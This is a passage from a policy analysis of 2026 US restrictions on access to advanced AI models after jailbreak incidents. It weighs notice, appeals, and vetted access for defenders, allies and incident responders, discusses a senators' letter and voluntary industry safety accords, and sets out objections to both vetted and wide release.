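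Anthropic benefits from a scale that rates its own incident as minor. The scale also measures only the danger of a jailbreak, not what defenders would lose from the response, so an official would have to weigh that loss separately. Independent testing before a decision would help with both problems. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so a quick internal test might have led officials to a narrower response.

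Advice about narrow weaknesses is fairly certain because the June case is well documented. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, so advice about how to respond to one is based only on reasoning.

### Details that decide who is hurt

A restriction can do much less harm to defenders if they get a few days' notice to finish urgent work and test a replacement. Greenberg Traurig warned that the June order could especially affect companies whose software automatically adopts a provider's newest model, and these companies may not know that they depend on it. But notice also gives attackers more time to use the model. A provider can reduce this risk by closing suspicious accounts immediately and giving notice to everyone else.

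Incident responders need an exception in place before an emergency begins, since even a two-day approval would have come too late for Hugging Face. If a withdrawal order exempted organisations already vetted for incident response, they could keep their access while officials decided the remaining cases.

Small organisations may gain little from an account even if they can get one. A regulated hospital, for example, has to supervise a new tool and fit it into its systems without interrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend reaching such defenders through the security and cloud companies that already serve them, and sending engineers to help with installation. They cite a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests that whoever controls a very dangerous model could use it to test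 other organisations' defences for them. A water company, for example, would get a list of its weaknesses without having access to the model.

Allied countries lost access in June along with adversaries. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to develop Europe's own AI. A list of allied institutions that keep access would reduce that incentive and protect Americans who depend on foreign software and suppliers.

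An identity check should match the reason for the restriction. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Approving whole organisations doesn't shut out their foreign employees, but it excludes independent researchers unless there is a separate route for them.

A restriction also needs an early review date, because forecasts of when substitutes will appear can be wrong by months. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models usually lag by about eight months. An official who used that figure to set an end date for limits on Mythos 5 would have chosen February 2027, but a model that matched Mythos 5 on network attacks was available to download about three months before then. A short restriction that officials could renew only after new tests would guard against such errors.

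### The senators' letter and US policy in December 2026

On 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, complained in a letter to six senior officials about the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but argued that customers who couldn't predict when they might lose access to an American model would turn to Chinese ones.

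They asked for an answer to nine requests within 30 days. Several of the requests concern the details that decide who is hurt:

- How affected companies would get notice, present technical evidence and appeal.
- What criteria officials would use to impose, narrow or lift a restriction, and how they would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.
- How they would avoid disrupting access for allies, operators of critical infrastructure, and foreign employees who pose no security risk.
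- Whether the restrictions had encouraged people to adopt Chinese models.

The senators' evidence for a shift to Chinese models is mixed. They cited one documented case, Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model during its investigation. They also noted that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but investors may have had other reasons to buy. None of the nine requests covers whether the restrictions hindered any attackers. Officials would need to know this to judge whether the disruption was worthwhile.

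President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic uncertainties such as which models it covers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to Fortune (2026), so the largest developers could plan around rules that their customers couldn't read.

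Critics say that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. The administration denies it, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a White House official said of GPT-5.6's launch that "no such permission is required or granted". The executive order rules out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any such scheme without a basis in statute. But the June withdrawal relied on existing export-control powers, so a company that had seen it had good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

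Policy in December 2026 still relies on voluntary commitments. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House published dates for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

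The auditors have no deadline. The dated commitments also don't cover notice, appeals or continued access for defenders if the government asks for another restriction.

### Objections to vetted access and to wide release

The Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy think tank, argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money and attention away from stronger defences. It cites the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the budget of CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, as an example of this neglect. The Center doesn't show that restrictions on AI led to the proposed cut, and a government can limit a model for a few months while paying for patches. The Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so its disagreement with supporters of vetted access is largely about how long restrictions should last.

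Favouritism is a more serious danger when a government chooses the users in secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other. Without published criteria, an outsider would struggle to detect this. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, still thinks a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to define that power and require disclosure and judicial review. Those safeguards would make favouritism easier to expose, though a restriction might end before a court rules on it.

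Slow approval can also waste the head start that vetted access is meant to provide. Providers can approve likely applicants before a launch and set deadlines for the rest. But faster checks let more impostors through, so using them only for the lower levels of access makes sense, with closer checks for people who want to write exploits.

The main objection to wide release is that attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, while flaws take longer to fix than to find. Ee and Kraprayoon fear a flood of new flaws that would overwhelm the people who fix them. Supporters of wide release can reply that vetted release has already produced a smaller flood, with thousands of unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger, and that wider access would give more maintainers a tool to write patches. That reply is reasonable for a hosted model with strong filters, since attackers have to get past the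 filters and the provider can tighten them or withdraw the model if misuse grows. It is much weaker for an open-weight release of a capability that no other model has, because the developer can't recall the copies if it has misjudged the danger.
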